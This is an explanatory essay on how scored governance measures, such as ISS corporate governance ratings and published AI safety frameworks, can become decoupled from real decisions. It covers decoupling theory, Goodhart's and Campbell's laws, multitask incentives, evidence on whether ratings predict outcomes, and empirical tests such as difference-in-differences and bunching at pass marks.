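# When scored governance measures stop telling you about decisions: corporate ratings and AI safety frameworks

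## What it means for a governance measure to come apart from decisions

A governance rating is a published score for how well a company governs itself. The firms that sell these ratings cannot sit in on board meetings, so they award points for features that outsiders can check, called scored items, and weight them to produce the score. These include having independent directors, publishing a bribery policy, and having a committee that oversees risk. Investors use the scores to choose shares and decide how to vote them, so companies with low scores have a reason to add the missing items.

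An imaginary manufacturer has no risk committee when a rating firm begins to award points for having one. The board picks three directors, writes them a charter and lists the committee in the annual report, and the company's rating goes up. The committee meets four times a year and hears presentations on product safety, currency exposure and cyber-attacks. Over five years the company launches eleven products, each on the date and in the form that the executives had settled before the committee met. Nobody has lied, since the committee exists and its members are qualified. But an investor who took the higher rating to mean that the company had become more careful about its products would have been wrong.

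Westphal's *The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility* draws on surveys and interviews about sustainability committees, which a growing number of boards have. Directors do not normally expect the full board to consider the committee's business when making strategic decisions. If the social or environmental side of a decision comes up at all, it tends to come up afterwards, while the company prepares what it will tell the public. Managers still cite the committees as evidence of commitment.

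### Decoupling and its two kinds

Sociologists call this gap decoupling, meaning that a formal policy or structure exists but does not govern what the organisation does. The term comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which defines formal structure as an organisation's offices, positions and programmes, together with the goals and policies that link them. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations have certain structures because law, the professions and public opinion treat them as proper. Having these structures brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work, whereas the prevailing theory held that organisations have formal structures because they help coordinate work.

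Structures that an organisation borrows for this reason tend to fit its work badly, because general rules may not suit particular tasks and rules from different sources conflict. If managers enforced the structure strictly, the work would suffer, and if they inspected closely, they would only record the mismatch. According to the paper, they therefore keep the structure but enforce it loosely. They delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and let inspection become ceremonial. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

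Meyer and Rowan expected the most decoupling where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Nobody can inspect a high-school graduate the way a customer can inspect a car, for example. Governance is surely hard to judge too, since a good risk committee's output is an accident that did not happen. They also expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper and differ a good deal in practice. If that is right, any score that counts what is on paper would miss much of the difference in practice. Their paper is theoretical, and it illustrates the mechanism with schools, hospitals and public agencies but does not measure how common it is.

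Decoupling does not imply deceit. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned, so an outsider cannot infer a motive from the gap alone.

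Most later research looked at policies that organisations adopt but do not carry out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this focus hides a more prevalent and more consequential gap, which they called means–ends decoupling, where the organisation carries out the policy but the policy does not produce the intended result. Suppose the manufacturer's charter requires the committee to review every product before launch. If the committee skips the reviews, it is failing to carry out the policy. Means–ends decoupling occurs if the committee reviews every product but uses a form whose questions have no bearing on the product's safety, so that it follows the policy without making buyers any safer.

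Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, count recycling and employee diversity programmes as likely examples of means decoupled from ends, because an organisation may carry them out well while they contribute little to its primary goals. Schnyder (2018), in *Investigating New Types of 'Decoupling'*, rightly objects that "ends" in this literature sometimes means a change in practice, sometimes an economic outcome and sometimes the organisation's core task. A recycling programme may achieve everything its designers hoped for and still contribute nothing to the company's core business. For a governance measure, it is more useful to define "ends" narrowly, as the result the company adopted the measure to achieve.

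Bromley and Powell also described how organisations move from a gap between policy and practice to a gap between practice and results. As outsiders demand more accountability, unused policies become a liability, and organisations start to do what their policies prescribe. But when the link between an activity and its result is unclear, inspectors can check only the activity. Bromley and Powell predicted that such monitoring makes internal structures more complex, keeps organisations in perpetual reform and often diverts resources from core goals. If a rating firm suspects that committees are idle and asks how many meetings and reviews they hold, companies will hold more of both. This may even make matters worse, because rules that inspectors can check have to be concrete and much the same for every company, and so suit some companies poorly.

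How far this shift has gone is unclear. Schnyder tracked the legal protection of minority shareholders in four European countries and the practices of individual firms there. He found that firms did not put some rules into practice, but he found no evidence of means–ends decoupling. An earlier study that also tracked changes over time found the same pattern. This may be because the results of shareholder protection show up in stock markets, whereas Bromley and Powell's argument concerns activities whose results are hard to see. Still, their claim that means–ends decoupling is now the more common kind is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding. The practical advice that follows from it is useful either way. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on researchers to move from studying whether companies carry out social-responsibility activities to studying how those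 activities affect the environment and society. Similarly, an investor can ask what the committee's meetings changed instead of whether it met.

### How a score becomes a target

Before companies earned rating points for having a risk committee, they had little reason to set one up unless they had a use for it. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies have a committee, and 16 of those committees can hold back a product. An outsider who sees a committee can be 80 per cent confident that it has real control. A rating firm notices the connection and starts to award points for having a committee. Soon 90 companies have one, but only the same 16 committees can hold back a product. The outsider's confidence should fall to about 18 per cent, even though those 16 work as before and everything in the companies' annual reports is true.

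The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart (2006) repeated the remark in an article on the European Central Bank. In *Goodhart's law*, a first-person account that a central-banking blog posted in 2018, he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, that a measure ceases to be a good one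 when it becomes a target.

Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property bust of those years would have weakened the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the relationships chosen as targets broke down most. Chance could explain part of that difference. The steadiest of several past relationships was steady partly by luck, which does not last. So when a scored item stops predicting anything, that alone does not prove that companies gamed it.

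He adds that authorities who set a target like to show success, so they may go easy on those who manipulate it, a point that people who rely on ratings tend to overlook. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, question whether the people who promote a practice always expect adopters to take it seriously. If they are right about some cases, perhaps nobody in those cases asked for a measure that would affect decisions.

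Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, formulated a related law in the 1970s while evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his cases was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to the gains in pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test, and only an outside evaluator discovered this. Campbell thought achievement tests were informative as long as teachers aimed at general competence. Under the contract, the tests stopped measuring learning and the teaching got worse. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to the process being measured as well as the loss of information, which is all that Goodhart's law covers. For a company, that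 damage is the more serious concern, because directors who run risk management to suit a rating may manage risk worse than they did before.

### When only one of two tasks earns points

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied the economics of that damage in a 1991 paper on jobs with several tasks. An employer can measure some of what a worker does and not the rest. Bonuses make the worker work harder, but they also steer attention. Write *t*₁ for effort on the measured task, *t*₂ for effort on the unmeasured one, and *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) for what the two together cost the worker. If the employer pays a bonus of *α* for each unit of *t*₁, and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the worker's best choice satisfies

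∂*C*/∂*t*₁ = *α* and ∂*C*/∂*t*₂ = 0.

Despite the zero, the worker still does some of the unmeasured task, because people work willingly up to the point where more would be a burden. When both tasks draw on the same hours, more of *t*₁ makes each further unit of *t*₂ more tiresome, so a higher bonus raises *t*₁ and lowers *t*₂. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does best to pay a flat wage with no bonus.

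The manufacturer is in a similar position. Suppose a committee costs 1 and earns 5 points, each worth 1 to the company because investors charge it less for capital. Giving someone outside sales the power to delay a product costs 20 in late launches and earns no points, because outsiders cannot see whether anyone would use that power. A company that cares only about its rating gains 4 from the committee and loses 20 from the power, so it sets up only the committee.

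A company that does care about safety can reach the same result. Suppose it expects the power to delay a launch to save it 22 in recalls and lawsuits, and its board will spend at most 20 on governance. Before the rating, the committee only costs money and the power nets 2, so the company has the power and no committee. Once the committee earns rating points, it nets 4, but having both would cost 21, which is over budget. The company therefore replaces the power with the committee. Its score rises from 0 to 5, but it loses the only arrangement that could have stopped a launch.

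The result depends on the budget. With 21 to spend, the company keeps both measures and the rating does no harm. The result also depends on the two measures competing. Somebody has to hold a power to delay, and if the committee is the natural body to hold it, points for committees could make the power easier to create. Whether a score displaces substantive measures is therefore a factual question about each scored item, which may take money and attention that the unscored measure needs or may make that measure easier to adopt.

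### Three cases that look alike from outside

When an investor sees a committee with no visible effect, the committee may have been symbolic from the day the board created it. It may also have once held back launches, then become lax after the company began earning points just for having it. Or it may work well while the company discloses it badly. Schnyder mentions recent research on "reverse decoupling", in which organisations change their practices in substance without adopting the matching formal policies.

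An effective committee can also leave little record of its influence. Executives who know that it will refuse a dangerous product do not propose one. Five years without a veto could therefore mean either that the committee never objects or that executives avoid proposals they expect it to refuse. The important question is whether the rule binds, meaning that it changed a decision from what it would have been without the rule. This can happen before the committee meets.

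Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from several years. Schnyder criticises research on decoupling for using data from a single point in time to study something that unfolds over years, and the same criticism applies to anyone who reads only the latest annual report. The most useful evidence dates from before the rating firm announced the scoring, since companies can start to adjust as soon as they hear about it. If the committee delayed launches or forced design changes in those years and then stopped, although the products were no less risky, it has lost influence. If the board created the committee after the announcement and decisions did not change, it was probably symbolic from the start. If internal records show that the committee changed decisions in both periods, the company has a disclosure problem. If the committee works by deterrence, the relevant evidence is in proposals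 that executives withdrew or rewrote before the committee saw them.

An analyst can also compare the scored measures with measures that never earned points. Goodhart's observation was persuasive because he could compare the measures of money that central banks had chosen with those they had not. If the unscored measures also became less informative about decisions in the same years, a recession or a new chief executive may explain the change better than the rating does.

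Outsiders rarely see board papers, so they often have to rely on the date on a charter, the size of the committee's staff, a court case or a former employee. Distinguishing a company that discloses poorly from one with a symbolic committee is still worthwhile, because the remedies differ. The first needs to publish more, while pressing the second for more disclosure would lengthen its annual report without changing its decisions.

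### Safety frameworks and release decisions

The same problem now arises for companies that build advanced AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if those risks appear. It typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards once a model reaches them. Legislators have begun to require these frameworks, and outside groups grade them, much as corporate ratings score risk committees. The earliest frameworks date from 2023, so there is only a short record from before anyone graded them.

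Above all, a framework should govern the release decision, meaning whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards the developer makes a model available. A model can do harm earlier, during training or internal use, and a framework may cover those stages too. But release puts the model's abilities in the hands of people the developer does not know, and a developer that publishes the model's files cannot take them back. Compliance also costs most at release. Writing and publishing a framework is cheap, like the committee that cost 1, while holding back a finished model as competitors release theirs is expensive, like the power that cost 20.

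Both kinds of decoupling can occur with AI safety frameworks. A developer may find that its model has crossed a threshold and release it without the safeguards its framework requires. Or it may run every test in the framework and release a model that passes them all but has a dangerous ability the tests could not detect.

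## What corporate governance ratings count and what they predict

Rating firms have scored ordinary companies for more than twenty years, long enough for researchers to compare the scores with how the companies later fared. It helps to read the scorecard before relying on a score, because it shows what a company has to do to earn points. The best-documented scorecards come from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser that recommends how institutional shareholders should vote at company meetings.

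### How ISS builds a rating

ISS introduced its Corporate Governance Quotient, or CGQ, in 2002. *Benchmarking Corporate Governance* (Boone, Currin and colleagues, 2008), a set of slides for company lawyers, lists its 63 criteria in four weighted groups: the board (40 per cent), pay (30), takeover defences (20) and audit (10). ISS took most of its answers from public documents and gave each company a percentile from 0 to 100, ranking it against its industry or share index. Companies could submit corrections on a website, but ISS counted a fact only if it was already public.

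In 2010 ISS replaced CGQ with Governance Risk Indicators, which graded four areas separately and gave no overall score. According to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010), ISS also stopped giving extra credit to companies whose directors took ISS's own courses. ISS brought back a single score in 2013 with QuickScore, the forerunner of today's QualityScore.

In *Governance QualityScore* (March 2026), ISS STOXX describes a library of more than 300 factors, of which ISS uses up to 209 for any one company. ISS still works only from disclosed information. It ranks each company against the others in its region and assigns it to one of ten groups, from 1 (lowest governance risk) to 10 (highest). Companies can ask for corrections during most of the year, and before each annual method change they have two weeks to check their answers, including those to new questions.

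These checks catch factual errors, but ISS can't learn from them whether a committee ever changed a decision. A company gets no points for an effective practice that it never discloses.

Converting points into ranks also hides how far apart companies are. *Are Corporate Governance Ratings Biased?*, a preprint, lists ISS's questions for US companies from 2013 to 2021 in an appendix, with statistics on the points. In 2021 the most valuable single answer for a company in the S&P 500 index earned 1.125 points. Half of the index, the companies in groups 3 to 7, fell within about four points of one another. A company with 7.9 points was in group 5, and it could have reached group 3 by changing one answer from zero to the maximum. Two companies in group 10, however, could differ by almost 18 points. An investor who treats the steps between groups as equal will therefore overestimate the differences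 between companies in the middle of the scale and underestimate those at the bottom.

Because the ranks are relative, a company can also fall in rank without changing anything, if its competitors add scored items or ISS changes the weights. Boone and colleagues describe a mid-sized company whose CGQ rose from 68 in 2005 to 95 in 2007, then fell to 76 in 2008. No shareholder, analyst, regulator or journalist commented on it to the company during those four years.

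According to Posner's *ISS updates CGQ ratings*, ISS began in 2006 to give credit for reforms "in progress" on two criteria. One was the classified board, where only some directors stand for election each year. A company could now earn credit once it had passed a proposal to elect all directors annually, even before it held such an election. The other was the separation of chairman and chief executive. A company could earn credit while one person still held both jobs if it had some structure to counterbalance that person.

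The first of these is defensible, since a company that has passed the proposal has committed itself to a date. The second is harder to defend, because the counterbalance may be permanent and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it works. In both cases the company receives the points before it makes the change they are supposed to record.

### Documents, structures and conduct

A quick way to read any scorecard is to separate the items that record a document or structure from those that record something the company did. ISS's questions for US companies include both kinds, sometimes on the same subject.

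| Subject | Document or structure | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' shareholdings | Guidelines require directors to own shares | Directors with over a year's service do own shares |
| Repricing of share options | The pay plan forbids it | The company did it without shareholder approval in the last three years |
| Accounts | Number of financial experts on the audit committee | The company restated its accounts in the last two years |
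| Shareholder proposals | Shareholders can act by written consent | The board responded adequately to a proposal that won a majority |
| Information security | The company has a training programme | The company suffered a breach in the last three years |
| Succession of the chief executive | The company discloses that it has a formal plan | No question |
| Evaluation of the board | The company discloses a policy of annual evaluation | No question |

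A company can supply most of the middle column with a board resolution and a paragraph in its annual report, and the paragraph alone may be enough. When ISS added the question on board evaluation, Davis Polk's *ISS Announces Upcoming Launch of Governance QuickScore 3.0* said that most companies already evaluated their boards, so the change might just produce more disclosure.

Items on conduct are harder for a company to meet just to raise its score, but they have weaknesses too. A restatement affects the score only after the accounts have gone wrong. A breach may reflect bad luck, and a company that never looks for breaches will report few.

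The weights matter more than the number of items. Of the eight most heavily weighted criteria in CGQ, seven recorded a structure, a rule or the law of the state where the company was incorporated. Three of those seven measured, in different ways, how many directors were independent. The remaining criterion, the rate at which the company issued share options and other equity pay, recorded conduct.

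The newest questions, three on artificial intelligence that ISS added for US companies in October 2025, continue the pattern (Ervine 2025, *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore*). ISS now asks whether the board oversees AI, how many directors have AI skills, and whether the company has policies on developing, deploying and monitoring it. These questions apply to listed companies generally, unlike the safety indices that grade AI developers. A company could answer all three well without having delayed or altered an AI system. On information security, by contrast, ISS had asked about breaches as well as training.

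### Whether the scores predict anything

A scorecard that counts structures could still be useful if companies with those structures had fewer problems. Rating firms said these companies did. ISS told customers that its ratings could have helped investment managers avoid the losses at Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals.

In *Rating the Ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008) tested such claims using four firms' ratings as of 31 December 2005. CGQ covered 5,059 companies in their sample. GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) scored 1,565 companies on hundreds of yes-or-no items. Analysts at The Corporate Library (TCL) graded 1,906 companies from A to F using their own judgement rather than a checklist. Audit Integrity's rating, AGR, covered 6,714 companies. It included some governance measures but relied mainly on suspicious patterns in the companies'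 accounts.

The four firms' ratings mostly disagreed, though they should have agreed if all four had measured the same thing. CGQ and GMI had a correlation of 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation for every other pair was between −0.01 and 0.08, so a company with a good grade from TCL was about as likely as any other to have a good CGQ.

The researchers then followed the companies into 2006 and 2007 and compared the ratings with five outcomes: earnings restatements, shareholder class-action lawsuits, operating profit relative to assets, Tobin's Q (roughly, a company's market value relative to the book value of its assets), and share returns beyond what standard risk factors explain. For every outcome except share returns, they ran the tests with and without controls such as company size or the previous year's result, to see whether the ratings added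 anything to those figures.

| Outcome for companies with higher ratings | CGQ | GMI | TCL | AGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements | No link | Fewer | No link | Fewer |
| Lawsuits | More, but no link with controls | Fewer, only with controls | Fewer, but no link with controls | Fewer |
| Operating profit | No link | Weakly lower, but no link with controls | Higher, but not with controls | Higher |
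| Tobin's Q | Lower, but no link with controls | Higher, only with controls | Higher, but no link with controls | Lower, but no link with controls |
| Share returns | No link | No link | Weakly higher | Higher |

CGQ, the most prominent of the four ratings, performed worst. The main results show no useful link between CGQ and any outcome, although it predicted fewer restatements in one variant of the restatement test, limited to companies that all four firms had rated.

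Even the successes were small in practice. GMI's rating predicted restatements best, so the researchers checked how much it would have helped an investor trying to spot them. Of 1,489 companies, 108 restated. A model using only ordinary financial data correctly flagged 11 of them and raised 87 false alarms. Adding GMI's rating increased the correct flags to 28 and the false alarms to 212. The 17 extra correct flags came with 125 extra false alarms, so adding the rating is worthwhile only if missing a restatement is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers also tested the model on the same companies they used to build it, which made the rating look more useful than it would be on new companies.

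AGR did best overall. Share returns for the best and worst tenths of companies on AGR differed by about one percentage point a month, mostly because the worst tenth did badly. AGR was also the rating least related to governance variables. More than 90 of these variables together explained 49 per cent of the variation in CGQ and 5 per cent of the variation in AGR. This is some evidence for monitoring records of what a company did, in this case its accounting, rather than records of its structures. The comparison is imperfect because Audit Integrity designed AGR to find accounting trouble, and two of the outcomes are closely related to that.

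CGQ may have failed because of its design. ISS said it had run more than 4,000 statistical tests linking governance to 16 measures of risk and performance, and had weighted the criteria by their correlation with risk and past performance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 4,000 tests would produce about 200 apparent links by chance even if none of the criteria mattered. Weights chosen this way can fit past data well without predicting future results. Daines and colleagues had no direct evidence that this happened, but they found that ISS's grades for takeover defences had a correlation of only 0.25 from one year to the next. Takeover defences seldom change, and TCL's grades for them had a correlation of 0.94, so ISS had probably changed its model.

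They proposed that rating firms publish how well their scores predict later outcomes. ISS STOXX says in its *Checklist for Singapore Code of Conduct* (2025), which covers its sustainability ratings in general, that it analyses its methods and outputs internally and gives clients details on request, but does not publish the analyses. Outsiders therefore still depend on academic tests.

### The missing link with voting advice

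Directors told Daines and colleagues that they believed the ratings influenced how ISS advised shareholders to vote. If so, a company would have good reason to care about its CGQ even if the rating predicted nothing. The researchers checked the directors' belief against about 17,000 votes. A company whose CGQ was 28.5 points higher, a large difference on a scale of 100, was only about 6 percentage points more likely to have ISS's support for a proposal. Shareholders gave slightly less support to proposals at companies with higher ratings. ISS's advice was associated with a difference of more than 20 percentage points in the vote.

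Some gap between the ratings and the voting advice is understandable, because voting advice concerns a particular proposal, and a well-governed company can propose a bad pay plan. But ISS sold CGQ as a measure of overall governance quality, so it is odd that its own voting advice had so little to do with the rating.

The ratings in this test predate ISS's 2006 update, which made its advice to withhold votes from directors an input to CGQ. ISS also uses its voting recommendations in QualityScore today. A modern study might well find a stronger link, but part of it would come from ISS including its own advice in the score. The same update added past restatements to CGQ, so any test of whether later versions predict restatements has to exclude those already counted in the score.

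### Why share prices can react to a rating that predicts little

*Do Corporate Governance Ratings Change Investor Expectations?* (Guest and Nerino, 2019) reached a more favourable result by looking at share prices around the day ISS announced a rating change. The sample contained 18,911 changes to CGQ and QuickScore between 2005 and 2016, excluding cases where other news could have moved the price. The paper reports that downgrades were associated with a return of −1.14 per cent over three days, after adjusting for market movements.

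That figure applies to 340 downgrades of more than two points on a ten-point scale, under 3 per cent of all downgrades. The 737 downgrades of more than one point had an average return of −0.70 per cent. Across all 13,432 downgrades there was no significant fall, and upgrades had no significant effect.

Daines and colleagues also looked at announcements and found almost no reaction. Guest and Nerino reproduced that result, then showed that it depended on grouping upgrades and downgrades together. When they separated the two, larger downgrades by ISS and TCL were associated with larger price falls. This convincingly corrects the earlier work on announcements, but it does not affect the tests of restatements and lawsuits.

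A price reaction shows that investors changed their expectations, but a rating has predictive power only if the expected trouble arrives. Investors may mark a company down because they trust ISS, or because they expect others to sell, and the company may then do well. A rating might also predict lawsuits accurately without moving the price, because investors had already learned about the same risks elsewhere.

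If the share price adjusts to a downgrade within three days, later returns need not show anything unusual. CGQ could therefore have contained information even though it failed to predict returns. This would not explain a failure to predict restatements or lawsuits, because whether they happen does not depend on what the share price did beforehand.

Guest and Nerino think that the ratings did contain information about governance. Prices fell even when none of the company's underlying answers had changed in the previous twelve months, so investors were not just reacting late to those changes. The falls were larger at companies with more spare cash and fewer opportunities to grow, where weak control of managers would do the most damage. Prices also did not recover within ten days, as they might have if funds had simply been forced to sell. These results fit their view, but they also fit the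 possibility that investors took ISS's opinion seriously, and ten days is too short to show whether that opinion was right.

### Whether ISS favours its clients

ISS has also sold advice to the companies it rates, including advice on how to improve their scores, which gives it a motive to rate its clients generously. *Are Corporate Governance Ratings Biased?* tests for this in ratings from 2013 to 2021, using company size as a proxy for being a client because large companies are more likely to be clients. It finds no sign that large companies received higher scores than their governance answers warranted, or that they gained when ISS adjusted its model, including around changes in ISS's ownership that could have altered its incentives.

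The proxy is crude because many large companies may not be clients, which would make a real bias harder to see. Still, the preprint's explanation is plausible. ISS's analysts have little discretion over these ratings, and anyone can check the answers. By contrast, earlier research found bias in ISS's voting advice, which involves more judgement.

The study's finding of no bias does not rule out decoupling, because the study controls for a company's visible governance features. Suppose a client pays for advice, adds three scored items and rises two groups. ISS has scored the client correctly, and the study would rightly find no bias, even if those items changed nothing about how the client makes decisions. Checkable items make favouritism difficult, but they are also the easiest for a company to add just for the score.

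### Why weak prediction does not prove gaming

CGQ predicted little, but the evidence does not show that this was because companies had learned to game it. A criterion may never have mattered, in which case companies that adopted it sincerely would have the same outcomes as those that adopted it for the points.

Another possibility is that no single standard suits all companies. *The Promise and Peril of Corporate Governance Indices* (Bhagat, Bolton and Romano, 2008) argues this and concludes, as quoted by Boone and colleagues, that the most effective governance institution "appears to depend on context". For example, a fully independent board might raise annual profit by 2 per cent at companies with scattered shareholders and lower it by 2 per cent at companies whose founder knows the business far better than any outsider. With equal numbers of each, a researcher would find no average link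 between independence and profit, although independence affects profit at every company. A rating that gives every company the same points for independence would not predict profit, even if no company had gamed it.

The outcomes are also imperfect measures of governance. Daines and colleagues point out that a company has to detect an error before it can restate its accounts, so some of the worst-governed companies may never restate theirs. They also stress that a poor rating system does not mean that governance is unimportant.

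Showing that companies gamed a criterion requires evidence from before it earned points, and by the end of 2005 companies had already had about three years to adapt to CGQ. ISS's list of questions is more useful for this because it shows when each question entered the US model. For example, questions about shareholders' right to put their own candidates on the company's ballot entered in 2015, and most questions about information security entered in 2021.

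The dates need checking against older scorecards. Board evaluation appears in the list from 2014, but CGQ had already included board performance reviews among its criteria. ISS sometimes provides a cleaner baseline by collecting data before scoring it. In 2018 it began collecting figures on how widely directors' years of service varied but gave them no weight in the first year, according to Cooley's *Updates to ISS Governance QualityScore and Special Data Verification Period Open* (2018). Companies could guess that the figures would later be scored, but changing them that year would not have raised their scores.

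## Testing how firms respond once a feature is scored

Baselines like ISS's 2018 figures on directors' years of service are rare, so researchers usually have to estimate what companies would have done without the score. They can track a feature before and after someone announces that it will count, look for bunching (unusually many companies just on the passing side of a threshold), or compare companies that receive a rating with similar companies that do not. Any of these tests can show that companies responded to a score, but finding out whether they use what they adopted requires evidence from inside the company.

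### Change after an announcement

Suppose a rating firm announces that risk committees will earn points, and over the next two years the number of companies with one rises from 20 to 60 out of 100. That increase probably overstates the effect of the announcement, because boards may have been adding committees of all kinds. If the number with technology committees, which earn no points, rose from 10 to 25 in the same period, a better estimate is (60 − 20) − (25 − 10), or 25 companies. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

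The estimate is right only if both kinds of committee would have spread equally fast without the announcement. An analyst can't observe that directly but can check whether they spread at the same pace in earlier years. The assumption often fails because rating firms tend to score features that investors are already asking for.

Announced criteria can have large effects. In 2017 BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, began campaigns for more women on company boards. *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity* (Gormley, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the campaigns led American companies to add at least 2.5 times as many female directors in 2019 as in 2016. *Continuity and Change on Corporate Boards* (2026) reports that the campaigns, along with a California law on female directors, especially helped women who had never been on a board, so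 the increase did not come only from giving more seats to the few women who already sat on several. These were real changes in who sat on boards, but a count of directors cannot show whether the boards then decided anything differently.

### Pay changes before a shareholder vote

Executive pay is a better place to look for costs because companies must announce most changes to it, and the share price can then react. Since 2011 the Dodd-Frank Act has required most American public companies to hold an advisory shareholder vote on executive pay, known as say-on-pay. Boards knew the policies of ISS and its main competitor, Glass Lewis, before the first votes, so they could change their pay programmes in time to win a favourable recommendation.

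Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013), in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, studied 2,008 companies that held their first required vote on pay in 2011. Because the vote was new, companies that made changes beforehand could not have been responding to the previous year's result. The average support for pay programmes shows that boards had good reason to worry about the proxy advisers.

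| Adviser | Support when it recommended voting against | Support otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 68.7 per cent | 93.4 per cent |
| Glass Lewis | 76.2 per cent | 93.7 per cent |

Part of each gap must come from the pay programmes themselves, since the advisers presumably objected to worse ones. The study's comparison among companies that ISS opposed is more useful. Support averaged 63.5 per cent where shareholders had a record of siding with ISS against management, and 73.5 per cent where they did not. This suggests that ISS's advice moved votes, although the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. Only 32 companies lost the vote outright, but at about 13 per cent of companies, at least a fifth of votes were against the pay programme.

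Boards responded before the vote with changes such as tying more share awards to performance targets and dropping promises to pay executives' taxes on severance after a takeover. These changes were more common at companies that could expect opposition from ISS and whose shareholders tended to follow its advice. In a separate survey that the study cites, over 70 per cent of directors and executives said proxy advisers had influenced their pay programmes.

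Some boards made changes only after ISS had objected. Disney first asked its shareholders to ignore ISS's negative recommendation. On 18 March 2011 it removed the feature that had prompted the objection, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day. Larcker and colleagues found twelve companies that changed their pay programmes, or promised to, after sending shareholders the voting documents. ISS ended up supporting all twelve, reversing its earlier advice on nine.

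On the day of the announcement, the risk-adjusted return was 0.44 percentage points lower for pay changes that followed the advisers' policies than for other pay changes, a difference of $4.4 million for a company worth $1 billion. If the policies had picked out bad pay practices, shareholders should have welcomed the changes. The researchers did not find the same difference in earlier periods, and the 2015 journal version still concludes that the advisers led boards to make choices that reduced shareholder value.

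The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. A board that suddenly rewrites its pay programme may reveal that it expects an embarrassing vote, and investors may mark the shares down for that reason. The comparison with earlier periods does not rule this out, because boards had no vote to fear then. Larcker and colleagues acknowledge other possible interpretations but consider theirs the most plausible.

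Their earlier study of stock options provides some support. An option lets an employee buy shares at a fixed price, so it loses most of its appeal when shares trade far below that price. A company can then reprice the option, usually to stop staff from leaving. Among companies that announced repricings between 2004 and 2009, those that followed the proxy advisers' restrictive policies had weaker share-price reactions, and later had lower operating performance and higher staff turnover. Companies that were already doing worse may have been more anxious to please the advisers, but the higher turnover fits the idea that the restrictions made repricing less useful for keeping staff.

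In both cases the changes were real terms in real contracts, so if the researchers are right about the losses, this is means–ends decoupling.

### Bunching at a pass mark

The second test works well where there is a sharp line between passing and failing. An equity plan sets aside shares for paying executives and staff, and shareholders normally vote on it. Suppose an adviser scores these plans and supports every plan at or above a pass mark. An analyst sorts the plans into narrow bands of scores and, judging from bands further away, expects 40 plans in each of the two bands beside the pass mark. There are in fact 12 just below and 68 just above. The excess mass above the line is

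(observed − expected) / expected = (68 − 40) / 40 = 0.7.

The band just above the mark contains 28 more plans than the 40 expected, a surplus of 70 per cent. Chance would typically move a count of 40 by about 6 in either direction, so it is unlikely to explain the surplus. The band just below the mark has 28 fewer plans than expected, which suggests that companies adjusted plans that fell just short until they passed. If the companies had withdrawn those plans instead, there would be a gap below the mark but no surplus above it.

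The excess depends heavily on the expected number. If the analyst had expected 50 plans in the upper band, the excess would fall to 0.36. Analysts usually estimate the expected number by drawing a smooth curve through the bands on either side of the pass mark, leaving out those next to it, where companies' adjustments have distorted the counts. It also helps to compare years with different pass marks. If the pile-up moves with the mark, companies are almost certainly aiming at it.

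Bunching cannot show whether the 28 companies made their plans better for shareholders or made the smallest change that would add a point.

Gow, Larcker, McCall and Tayan (2013) examined equity plans from a time when ISS judged them mainly by cost. ISS estimated how much value a plan would transfer from shareholders to employees and compared it with a cap calculated for each company. Plans under the cap passed, so any clustering should appear just below it. Gow and colleagues found this pattern and concluded that companies were designing their plans to meet ISS's limits.

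### The Equity Plan Scorecard

ISS has since replaced the single cap with the Equity Plan Scorecard. Hauder's *The ISS Equity Plan Scorecard* describes how it worked in 2018. The scorecard awards points for the plan's terms, the plan's cost, and the company's record of granting shares. ISS generally supports a plan whose total reaches the pass mark. A few features, such as permission to reprice options without shareholder approval, can lead ISS to oppose a plan whatever its score.

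The scorecard also has smaller thresholds within it, such as one for how long the requested shares would last at the company's recent rate of use. Five years or less earns full points, up to six years earns half, and anything longer earns none. Leaving aside some of ISS's adjustments, a company that uses 2 million shares a year and requests 10.4 million has enough for 5.2 years and gets half the points. If it requests 10 million, it gets full points. Shareholders gain little from this reduction beyond the chance to vote on the next plan a couple of months sooner.

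Hauder, a pay consultant, also describes which points companies chose to earn. Most were willing to set a minimum period before employees could receive their shares, and to meet ISS's condition on dividends for shares not yet earned. But most gave up the points for letting the board release awards early only in cases of death or disability, and few would write ISS's preferred takeover terms into the plan. Companies took the points that required little of them and declined those that would have restricted the board. This is one consultant's account rather than a count of plans, but it matches the example of the imaginary manufacturer, which set up a committee but gave nobody the power to delay a launch.

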